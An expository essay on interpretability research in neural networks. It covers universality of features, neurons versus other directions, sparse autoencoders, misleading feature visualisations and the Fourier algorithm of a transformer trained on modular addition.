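All these circuits come from one network. The third claim in *Zoom In*, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which have different architectures. They also found some low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

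They called this evidence "anecdotal". Neurons in two networks can have highly correlated activations even if one detects fur and the other detects dogs' bodies. A proper test would first establish what the neurons in each network detect, then show that the same weights connect them within both networks.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* provides part of such a test. It reports detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network. Like those in InceptionV1, they are single neurons. Factorising the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a version of InceptionV3 again gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency component, in nearly symmetric arrangements, so these networks also build the feature in a similar way.

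These are all convolutional networks trained on photographs, so they might share features because they share a design. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provides evidence from an image transformer, which has a different architecture. In this model, line detectors combine to form a curve detector, which combines with other line detectors to form a detector for the upper half of a curve. InceptionV1 also builds curve detectors from line detectors.

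The evidence for universality is best for simple features in early layers, and Olah and colleagues left open whether those features are typical. Olah also mentioned some networks trained to play Atari games as an apparent exception, since they mostly don't seem to learn features that track anything meaningful. Researchers have since tested universality under more controlled conditions in small networks trained on modular arithmetic.

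### A possible counterpart in mice

Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks predicted an unknown feature and researchers then found it in animals. Curve detectors could not qualify, because neuroscientists already believed that brains contain them. Some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

A possible match came from a study of mice first posted in 2023 and published in 2026 as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. Ding, Tran and colleagues recorded neurons in the first cortical area that processes vision while mice viewed 5,100 photographs. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response, then used it to make one image that should excite the neuron most and 20 others that differed as much as possible while keeping the predicted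 response at 85 percent or more of the maximum. When they showed the images to the mice, the varied images produced on average 75 percent of the response to the best image.

Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two, responding to almost any section of a particular texture in one part and requiring a fixed pattern in the other. Images built to this scheme produced 86 percent of the response to the freely optimised varied images, compared with 31 percent for images built from a single texture. The textured part preferred higher spatial frequencies than the fixed part in about 77 percent of neurons, and lower ones in about 5 percent.

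Ding and colleagues also took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns. In the predictive model, 99.1 percent of the neurons preferred an image containing a boundary to one with uniform stripes. The preferred boundary was a change in the stripes' frequency alone for 39.2 percent of all neurons, in their orientation alone for 21.6 percent, and in both for 38.3 percent.

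This partly confirms the suggestion in *Zoom In*. The preference for fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other matches it closely, and the recordings from live mice make it unlikely that the two-part structure is only an artifact of the predictive model. But the researchers ran the striped-pattern test only in the model, which is itself a convolutional network.

The structures also differ. The InceptionV1 detectors combine two general texture detectors, so they should tolerate shifts of the pattern on both sides. In the mouse neurons, a scheme with two shiftable textures worked less well than one with a texture and a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues write that the property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be common to biological and artificial vision. An earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), suggested in its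 abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system, a bolder claim that the published abstract omits.

Even a perfect match between mouse and artificial neurons would support universality more than linearity, because two systems can detect the same property but represent it differently. Comparisons between artificial networks are convincing because of the weights, and the mouse study has only a limited equivalent. Ding and colleagues used a reconstruction of the wiring in one mouse to compare 706 connected pairs of neurons. The receiving neuron usually tolerated more variation in its preferred image than the sending neuron did, by 0.16 on the study's index, compared with 0.14 for nearby neurons that were not connected. The small gap between these figures fits the idea that the brain builds tolerant neurons from less tolerant ones, but it does not explain how a mouse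 neuron comes to prefer a change in frequency.

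## Testing whether neurons are better units than other directions

Most studies of InceptionV1 and CLIP examined single neurons, but a neuron is only one of infinitely many directions in a layer's activation space. If random directions looked just as meaningful, people's ability to name what a neuron detects would be little evidence about how the network organises its information.

### Random directions and rotated layers

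*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared neurons with random directions in AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and in a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each neuron, the researchers found the images outside the training set that activated it most. For each random direction, they did the same with a random weighted sum of all the layer's neurons. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. One direction in the MNIST network, for example, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the semantic information is in the space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

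This evidence consists of rows of images judged by eye. Similar images tend to produce similar activations, so the images furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that these images do not explain how a network behaves on other inputs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a score instead. They collected images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then compared these regions with the regions labelled with each concept. The neuron's score for a concept was the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. They counted a neuron as a detector of its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04. This threshold is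 low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 percent of their area, but they report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

The main test applied a random rotation to the activation space of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of the old neurons. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations reduced it by less. If most directions were equally meaningful, the number should have stayed about the same.

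The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer's weights can undo it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the layers above the rotated activations. The network reached 51.7 percent accuracy, compared with 51.9 percent when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. Later layers can therefore use features spread across many neurons about as well as features with their own neurons.

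The extended version also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues reached a different conclusion. After a random rotation, the best head detector's top images looked highly consistent, but it scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single neuron. Looking only at top images would have hidden this difference.

The rotation test is the better evidence. It shows that neurons are much better units than random directions, but not that they are the best directions available. It also provides little evidence about whether features are linear, because a feature that was a direction before the rotation is still one afterwards, and a linear probe would find it just as easily.

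### Why a feature might get its own neuron

The ReLU encourages features to line up with neurons. Suppose two features have strengths a and b, and two neurons compute a + b and a − b. If a is 1 and b is 3, the neurons compute 4 and −2, which the ReLU turns into 4 and 0. If both strengths are 2, the result is also 4 and 0, so later layers receive the same input in both cases. With one neuron per feature, both strengths would pass through unchanged. But a mixture with only positive weights also passes through unchanged, so the ReLU favours separate neurons only to a limited extent.

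Elhage and colleagues studied when this pressure prevails by adding a ReLU to the middle layer of their toy model. The network had to pass ten features through five neurons and recover them, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. Models this small were hard to optimise, so they trained 1,000 for each setting and examined the one with the lowest error.

| How often each feature is active | Features with their own neuron | Features that share neurons |
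|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time or more | 5 | None |
| 20 to 50% | 3 | 3, across two neurons |
| 15% | 2 | 5, across three neurons |
| 12% | 1 | 6, across four neurons |
| 5 to 8% | None | 8, across five neurons |
| 4% or less | None | Each feature uses a pair of neurons |

The most important features kept their own neurons the longest, so monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can exist side by side in one layer, as they do in InceptionV1. In the last row, five neurons form ten pairs, enough for all ten features. If image networks behave like the toy model, they should have many polysemantic neurons, because most positions in an image contain no curve or dog's head.

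Elhage and colleagues warned that it is unclear how much of this generalises. Their network only has to copy its input, so it does not need the ReLU in the middle, and when it can, it learns to shift all the activations above zero, where the ReLU has no effect. They also trained a network to compute absolute values, which does require a ReLU. With three features and six neurons, each feature had two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative.

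A feature can have a dimension to itself without lining up with a neuron. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the original toy model, which has no ReLU on its hidden layer. As long as the network represents no more features than it has dimensions, their directions can all be at right angles. But the directions need not lie along the neuron axes, because nothing in that layer favours those axes.

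Training methods also affect how well features line up with neurons. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's activations during training. Zhou and colleagues found that using it in AlexNet considerably reduced the number of concept detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. They suspected that the method lets a network rotate its axes more easily. Morcos and colleagues found that neurons in networks with batch normalisation were less selective for single categories of image. A scarcity of monosemantic neurons may therefore reflect the training method more than how the network represents features.

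### Removing selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues found that neurons selective for one category were generally no more important than others, which is a reason not to rely on such neurons. They measured selectivity with an index that compares a neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most with its average for the rest. The index runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (active for one category only). In a network trained on MNIST, the correlation between this index and the damage from removing the neuron was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was negative, but this came almost entirely from early layers. Early layers mostly detect things like edges and textures, so selectivity for whole categories is a poor measure of what their neurons do.

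The main reply is that average accuracy hides the damage to individual categories. In a place-recognition network, Zhou and colleagues found that removing one waterfall-selective neuron reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone reduced accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. Removing the ten most informative neurons for a category reduced accuracy on it by more than 40 points on average, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

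Bau and colleagues extended their 2020 ski-resort experiment to all 365 place categories. Removing the 20 neurons most important to a category reduced the network's accuracy at recognising it to 53.0 percent on average, where guessing would give 50 percent. They also found that the neurons that best matched a labelled concept were those important to many categories. This helps to reconcile the results, because a tree detector is useful for recognising many kinds of place and so would score as unselective on an index based on categories.

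Another objection is that ablation shows only what a trained network depends on, and a network trained differently might not need selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training objective that discouraged selectivity for categories. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from the results that networks do not need to learn such selectivity and sometimes do better without it, and suggests that studying it in single neurons may be a "red herring". However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning in the early epochs (passes through the training data).

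Whole categories may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes work by Ukita in which removing neurons selective for orientation harmed accuracy more than removing less selective ones. Curve detectors are selective for orientation, so this result is more relevant to them than the results about categories are. The paper also warns that ablating single neurons can mislead in general, because other neurons may carry the same information.

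The experiments with the modified objective, like the retraining after a rotation, show that a network can perform well without having a neuron for each category. They are not evidence against linear features, because a network can still represent a category as a direction across many neurons when training discourages it from using a single one.

### Asking people to predict activations

Researchers who label neurons may overestimate how well their labels fit. A stricter test is whether people who have seen examples of what activates a neuron can predict its response to new images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test on 767 neurons (some in layers without a ReLU) from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses from crowd workers, of which about 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

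In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least. These examples were either photographs or feature visualisations. The participant then decided which of two new photographs activated the neuron more. In the easiest version, one was among the most activating photographs in ImageNet and the other was among the least. The researchers chose the neurons at random, so the sample was not biased towards neurons that are easy to describe.

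When the examples were photographs, participants answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs for every network. Neither network size nor the amount of training data made a practical difference, although the networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and their training data from about a million to 400 million images. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and some of the most recent did slightly worse.

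The experiment shows no sign that larger networks give more features their own neurons. There was good reason to expect this trend, because a larger network has more neurons and so could rely less on superposition. Elhage and colleagues even assume, in their definition of a feature, that a sufficiently large network would give features their own neurons. However, 89 million parameters may be far too few for a fair test of that definition.

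The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the extreme photographs with ones nearer the middle of each neuron's range. Even at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it was close to chance. How well people predicted a neuron in the easy version was not a reliable guide to how well they predicted it in the harder versions.

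Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the moderately activating photographs might reflect a different function of the neuron, which would make the harder task unfair. They thought this unlikely because the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. Their argument is not fully convincing, because several features with overlapping activation ranges could also add up to a smooth curve. CLIP's East Africa neuron, for example, seems to have different meanings at high and medium activations.

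The experiment is therefore good evidence that the typical neuron can be only partly understood from its top images. It does not compare neurons with other directions, and Zimmermann and colleagues say that their method assumes features line up with neurons. Participants did better than chance, so this assumption can't be entirely wrong, but features arranged in other ways could produce the same scores.

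### Feature visualisations made to mislead

Feature visualisation was important evidence for curve detectors because it seemed to separate what makes a neuron fire from what merely correlates with its firing. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the images feature visualisation produces can be unrelated to how a neuron responds to photographs.

They added four neurons to InceptionV1 and connected them to two existing ones, which detect feathers and donuts. One new neuron distinguished photographs from the synthetic images made by feature visualisation, with 99.49 percent accuracy. The circuit's output neuron copied the feather detector when the input was a photograph and the donut detector when it was synthetic. Feature visualisation of the output neuron therefore showed a donut, although the neuron responded to feathers in every ordinary image.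 The same method could make neurons appear to detect the Mona Lisa. Applying it to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

The researchers' second method needed no classifier. Feature visualisation usually drives activations far higher than any photograph does, so they added components that activate only at those higher levels. The visualisations of all 512 neurons in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

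Few researchers are likely to study a sabotaged network, so the test on an unmodified InceptionV1 is more important. Geirhos and colleagues used the last layer because each neuron there stands for a known category. They measured how similarly the network processes photographs of a category and the visualisation made for it. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a visualisation resembled those for photographs of its category about as little as the activations for photographs of other categories did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

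They also proved that the images that most and least activate a neuron do not determine how it responds to other images, because a different function could have the same two extremes and behave differently in between. Without knowing more about the neuron, one cannot even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, so feature visualisation may still work for many real neurons.

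Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining it with other evidence, such as photographs. The work on curve detectors mostly follows this advice, since it also used blind labels, drawn curves and weights. The test on the unmodified network covered only the last layer, while visualising a curve neuron in layer 3b uses only the first few layers. The criticism of feature visualisation most weakens the claim that 3b:379 has no second meaning. The method can expose a second meaning, as it did for the neuron that responds to cats and cars, but its failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

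### Searching for directions that are not neurons

Neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, but they are often still hard to interpret, which is a reason to look for better directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compares neurons with other directions using an automated measure of interpretability rather than a researcher's judgement of each neuron. In convolutional networks trained on real images, some directions not aligned with any single neuron scored higher than individual neurons. Sometimes a combination of a few neurons was easier to interpret than any of the neurons in it.

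This is compatible with the rotation test. A random rotation mixes all 256 neurons of a layer, while the better directions here combine only a few neurons, so the neuron axes can be far better than random directions without being the best.

Sparse autoencoders search for such directions by training. Gorton applied them to the first five layers of InceptionV1, approximating each vector of activations x as

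x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, the d's are directions that the autoencoder learns, and the f's measure how strongly each direction is active. A penalty on the f's keeps most of them at zero for any one input. In the later layers, the dictionary had eight times as many directions as there were neurons. Gorton trained the autoencoders on up to five billion activations and examined images from the whole range of each feature's activation, instead of only the top ones.

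The most striking result was the features that fill gaps in the curve family, but the autoencoder also found directions that closely match the known curve neurons. Its training objective does not favour neuron axes over other directions, so the match is partly independent evidence that those neurons are good units.

Gorton called the study a "very early report" and presented examples without measuring how typical they were. InceptionV1's layers consist of parallel branches, and the main experiments covered only one branch in each of the last two layers. Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all of layer 3b and found many features spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated on the branch with the curve detectors had only about 80 percent of its weight there. Any dictionary trained on one branch will therefore miss some features or capture only part of them.

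*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models like CLIP that combine images and text. Researchers have also used it extensively on language models.

### Regions instead of directions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) uses a dictionary of directions to study DINOv2, an image transformer trained without labels, and argues that directions do not fully describe the model's concepts. Part of the argument comes from how attention works. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so the output stays within the shape whose corners are those vectors. The layer then adds the heads' outputs.

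According to the paper, the vector for one patch of an image might therefore be the sum of a point near the "rabbit" corner of an animal shape, a point near the "brown" corner of a colour shape, and a point near the "fluffy" corner of a texture shape. Each concept would be a region of one of these shapes rather than a direction. The set of all vectors that can be made by adding one point from each shape is called a Minkowski sum.

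This proposal differs from a linear representation mainly in how a feature's strength can vary. If "rabbit" is a direction, its strength can in principle increase without affecting other animals. If it is a corner, a patch can become more rabbit-like only by becoming less like the other animals, and it can't go beyond the corner. Vectors from different groups still add, so the representation is linear in that respect, but features can't scale without limit.

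The argument about attention is exact for the output of a single head but less conclusive for a whole transformer, where MLP layers also add to the residual stream and each layer's output is mixed with those of earlier layers. The paper therefore also looks for signs of this geometry in DINOv2's activations. The argument doesn't apply to InceptionV1, which has no attention heads.

### What a dictionary of directions cannot prove

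A sparse autoencoder describes activations as a sum of directions whatever structure the activations have, so it would be circular to treat the directions it finds as proof that features are directions.

Several single directions can together closely approximate a feature that is not a single direction, such as points on a circle. Suppose twelve directions are spaced equally around the circle, and each point is described using only the nearest one. Every point is within 15 degrees of a direction, so this captures at least 93 percent of each point's squared length, and about 98 percent on average. Each direction would be active only for one short stretch of the circle, and a researcher would probably report twelve monosemantic features. The curve detectors may be a real example, since a single multi-dimensional block can cover all their orientations.

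The same circularity can affect a whole literature. Lee and colleagues list nearly 40 papers that assume the linear representation hypothesis to justify methods such as sparse autoencoders, probes and steering, and 11 that report examples in its favour. Some papers are on both lists. If later researchers cite the success of these methods as support for the hypothesis, they may be treating an assumption as a finding.

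Sparse autoencoders can still provide some evidence, because they can fail. A dictionary that needed a very large number of directions, or left much of the activations unexplained, would count against describing the activations with a few directions. Success is more informative when compared with a rival method that could have done better, such as one that looks for regions or multi-dimensional blocks using the same number of parameters. The arrangement of the learned directions can also reveal structure that the method could not represent. In DINOv2, *Into the Rabbit Hull* found pairs of opposite directions that form the positive and negative ends of a single axis. It also found that information about a patch's position in the image was compressed into two dimensions.

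## The full algorithm of a small network trained on modular addition

In a small enough network, researchers can follow the whole computation from input to output, so they can read directions from the weights without a sparse autoencoder. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113.

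### The task and the training run

The input is three tokens: the numbers a and b, followed by an equals sign. Each number from 0 to 112 enters the network as a list of 113 entries, with a one at that number's position and zeros elsewhere. This format doesn't indicate that 5 is next to 6 or that the task involves addition. The network turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers. An attention layer with four heads moves information from a and b to the position of the equals sign, an MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons processes it, and the output weights compute a logit for each of the 113 possible answers.

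There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest. They used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it helps enough with the training questions.

The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but still failed on unseen ones. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100 percent. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported such late jumps in *Grokking* and called them grokking. To answer thousands of unseen questions correctly, the network must have learned some general rule, and Nanda and colleagues set out to find it.

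### Adding numbers by rotation

The rule represents each number as an angle on a circle, as in the clock example. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113.

The embedding first converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), at several frequencies. The attention and MLP layers then combine these values using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

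sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network now has the position of the sum on the circle, but it has to give a score to every possible answer c. The output weights do this with a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies to get the logit for c.

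A smaller case is easier to check by hand. Suppose the modulus is 7, a is 3 and b is 5, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for the number 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5. The first two identities give

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(a+b)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

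These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1. The third identity then gives each candidate's score. Candidate 2 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, so its score is (0.62)(−0.22) + (0.78)(0.97) ≈ 0.62.

| Candidate c | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
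| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers are close behind at 0.62. If these scores were the logits, the network would give the right answer a probability of only 31 percent. The near misses for frequency 2 are different answers, 4 and 5. Adding the scores from the two frequencies gives 2.00 for the right answer and 0.40 for the next-highest answers, which raises the right answer's probability to 59 percent.

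With 113 numbers, a single frequency works much worse because, whichever frequency the network uses, two wrong answers score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. At frequency 14, these are the numbers 8 above and 8 below the right answer. Frequency 35 gives those two numbers −0.990, so adding it separates them clearly from the right answer. The trained network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5.00 and the closest wrong answers, 16 away from it, would score 2.59.

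A network could also widen the gap by multiplying the scores from one frequency by a large number, but this would take larger weights, which weight decay discourages. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason their own small network, trained on addition modulo 67, also uses several frequencies.

### How the network multiplies

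Most of this algorithm is easy for a neural network. The embedding is a lookup table, so it can store any function of a number, including its cosine. The last step is also easy, because the output weights can contain cos(wc) and sin(wc), which are constants for a given c. Nanda's earlier write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, explains that the hard part is multiplying the cosines and sines of a by those of b, because this is not linear.

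Some of the multiplication happens in the attention layer. Each head outputs a weighted average of a vector from a and a vector from b, and the weights themselves depend on a and b. In this network, the weight on a was close to ½ + f(a) − f(b), where f is a wave of a single frequency, and b received the rest. If an entry of the two vectors is g(a) and g(b), where g is also a wave, the head's output is

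½(g(a) + g(b)) + (f(a) − f(b))(g(a) − g(b))

Multiplying out the brackets gives terms such as f(a)g(b), the products that the identities require. Two of the four heads produce these terms, one for frequency 35 and one for frequency 52. The other two heads share a frequency and vary in opposite ways, so their variations largely cancel and they mainly make the existing waves larger. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these heads make up for weight decay, which keeps the embedding small.

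Attention weights normally come from a nonlinear function, which could distort the waves, but the function is almost a straight line over the range this network uses. Replacing it with the best-fitting straight line made the network perform very slightly better.

ReLU neurons can also multiply approximately. Four of them are enough to compute |x + y| − |x − y|, which has the same sign as the product xy. Pearce and colleagues gave a small network 67 numbers already arranged in a circle and trained only the remaining weights. Five ReLU neurons were enough for perfect accuracy. They also proved that a similar construction is exact if each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU, since (x + y)² contains the term 2xy.

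In the transformer, attention and neurons both contribute to the multiplication, in a way that Nanda's write-up calls "highly convoluted". It is therefore clearer what the network computes at each stage than how it multiplies.

### Evidence from the weights and activations

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence that the network uses this algorithm, starting with the periodic patterns that appear throughout it. A Fourier transform can rewrite any list of 113 values as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies, but the embedding needs surprisingly few of them. Only six frequencies had a non-negligible size in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those, which the researchers call the key frequencies.

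A periodic embedding alone would not establish the algorithm. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network that memorised its training questions even though its embedding was periodic.

The output weights are better evidence. Nanda and colleagues combined the weights between the neurons and the logits into a single map from 512 activations to 113 logits. Such a map could depend on up to 113 independent directions in the neurons' activation space, but this one depends almost entirely on ten, a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five key frequencies. Approximating the map with these ten directions leaves a residual under 0.55 percent of the map's size.

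The algorithm makes a prediction about these directions. If the output weights multiply the activation along some direction by cos(wc), then that activation should equal cos(w(a+b)), up to a constant factor. The researchers measured it for every pair of inputs. At frequency 14, it was close to

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they very nearly are. The predicted wave explained 93.2 to 98.2 percent of the variance for each of the ten directions. This is a demanding test because the researchers found the directions in the weights and then confirmed their meaning in the activations.

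The logits also fit the prediction. A sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), with one fitted coefficient for each frequency, accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million logits (113 for each of the 12,769 questions).

The third line of evidence comes from approximating each neuron's activation with a constant, waves in a and b, and products of those waves, all at one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6 percent, a single frequency accounted for more than 85 percent of the variance. These neurons form five groups, one for each key frequency. Each group's output weights contain almost only that group's frequency, so the neurons work on each circle almost separately.

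### Replacing and removing parts of the network

The last line of evidence is ablation. The researchers measured its effect on the network's loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
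| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with their one-frequency approximations | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Restrict the neurons to waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Keeping only the ten directions halves the loss, while removing them makes the network worse than guessing. Removing any single key frequency from the logits increases the loss significantly, but removing any of the other frequencies does not increase it.

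Halving the loss makes no practical difference, because at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ the network already gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998 percent. Nanda and colleagues use the same reasoning to ignore a connection that bypasses the MLP layer. Removing it roughly triples or quadruples the loss, depending on the method, but the loss remains tiny and accuracy does not change. The small losses suggest that the simplified network works about as well as the original.

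The result for the ten directions also largely follows from the earlier finding about the output weights. If the logits depend on the neurons almost only through ten directions, removing those directions is bound to destroy the answer. Restricting the neurons to waves in a + b is the more independent check. The network could have been using some of the many other components of a neuron's activation, but the low loss shows that it doesn't need them.

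### From memorising to computing

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could trace the algorithm back through training. They removed these frequencies from the logits at each stage and measured how much worse the network did on the training questions. Memorised answers should remain correct, because they do not depend on a few particular frequencies.

In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training questions, and removing the key frequencies made little difference. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, performance on both training and test questions barely changed, but removing the key frequencies did more and more damage because the network was gradually replacing its memorised answers with the Fourier algorithm. From about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution, and performance on unseen questions suddenly improved only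 then. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a similar process in a two-layer network and also examines why training selects particular frequencies.

Test accuracy was therefore a poor measure of what the network had learned. The network was already using Fourier features thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped, but the remains of the memorised solution hid their effect on new questions.

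A network can learn the algorithm without grokking, which happens only under certain training conditions. When Nanda and colleagues trained on at least 60 percent of the questions, the network learned the general solution immediately. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), it never learned that solution. Pearce and colleagues likewise found that grokking disappears unless model size, weight decay and the amount of data are right.

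### What is linear in this network

Nanda and colleagues write that the cosine and sine of the sum "are linearly represented in the MLP activations". The evidence for this is unusually good because it shows both that these quantities can be decoded from the activations and that the network uses them downstream. The directions come from the output weights, so the network itself computes the weighted sums, and its answers depend on them. As cos(w(a+b)) varies between −1 and 1, the activation along its direction also varies roughly in proportion.

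By contrast, recovering cos(wa) from the embedding with a linear probe would be almost no evidence of what the network had learned. The embedding places 113 numbers in a space of 128 dimensions. Unless their vectors are linearly dependent, some weighted sum of the 128 entries gives any function of the number, such as whether it is prime. This is true even of random vectors before training. The informative finding is that, after training, almost all of the embedding's size lies in six frequencies.

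Nanda points out that any activations in this network are exactly a sum of fixed vectors multiplied by waves in a and b, because the waves can express any function of the two inputs. As with sparse autoencoders, the sum is therefore evidence that features add linearly only if it has few terms.

#### Numbers as positions on circles

As on the clock, the cosines and sines are linear features, but no single direction gives the number itself. Each possible answer c also has its own direction, because its logit is a weighted sum of activations. These 113 directions lie in about ten dimensions, so they overlap heavily. If the five frequencies had equal weight, the weights on the ten waves for two answers 16 apart would have a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

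One could therefore describe the sum as 113 overlapping one-dimensional features or as a few circles. In the Anthropic note of July 2024, Olah suggested that both descriptions may be valid for a multi-dimensional feature, because each point on it defines a direction with a fixed meaning. He thought the multi-dimensional description was more natural if the points in between also mean something, as when a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. We can't apply that test here, because this network never receives a number between 8 and 9. But the circles are the better description because they explain how the network adds. Increasing b by one turns the sum's position on each circle by a fixed angle, and a list of 113 separate directions would not explain that regularity.

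In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda expects networks' representations to be linear and also decomposable, which means that each feature can vary independently as far as the model is concerned. The modular addition network is only partly decomposable. It handles different frequencies almost separately, with different groups of neurons. But the cosine and sine of one frequency cannot vary independently, and neither can the two coordinates of the weekday circles in language models, so the natural unit in the modular addition network is a two-dimensional plane for each frequency.

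#### Neurons that respond to a frequency

A typical neuron in this network responds strongly to many scattered numbers, unlike a curve neuron, which detects curves. For example, part of a neuron's response may be a wave in the input a at frequency 42. If this wave peaks at 10, it is almost as high at 18 and 45, which lie close to 10 on the circle for that frequency, but it is well below average at 11. Someone who listed the inputs that most excite such a neuron, as researchers do for image networks, would see apparently unrelated numbers and might call the neuron polysemantic. A Fourier transform of the same neuron's response shows one clear frequency. Whether the neuron has a single meaning therefore depends on whether the candidate features are numbers or waves.

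A single neuron is also a poor guide to the sum. Nanda's write-up gives an approximation for one neuron of frequency 42, which accounts for more than 90 percent of its variance. With A = wa and B = wb, and the products rewritten as waves in the sum and the difference, it is

109 − 39(cos A + cos B) − 76(sin A + sin B) − 24 cos(A+B) + 36 sin(A+B) + 14 cos(A−B)

The final output uses only the waves in a + b, which account for about 11 percent of this formula's variance. Nearly all the rest comes from waves in a alone and b alone. These cancel when the output weights combine the neurons in the group, leaving the waves in a + b. The useful features are therefore directions across many neurons. The neuron axes still separate one frequency from another, but within a frequency no single neuron has to represent the cosine or the sine.

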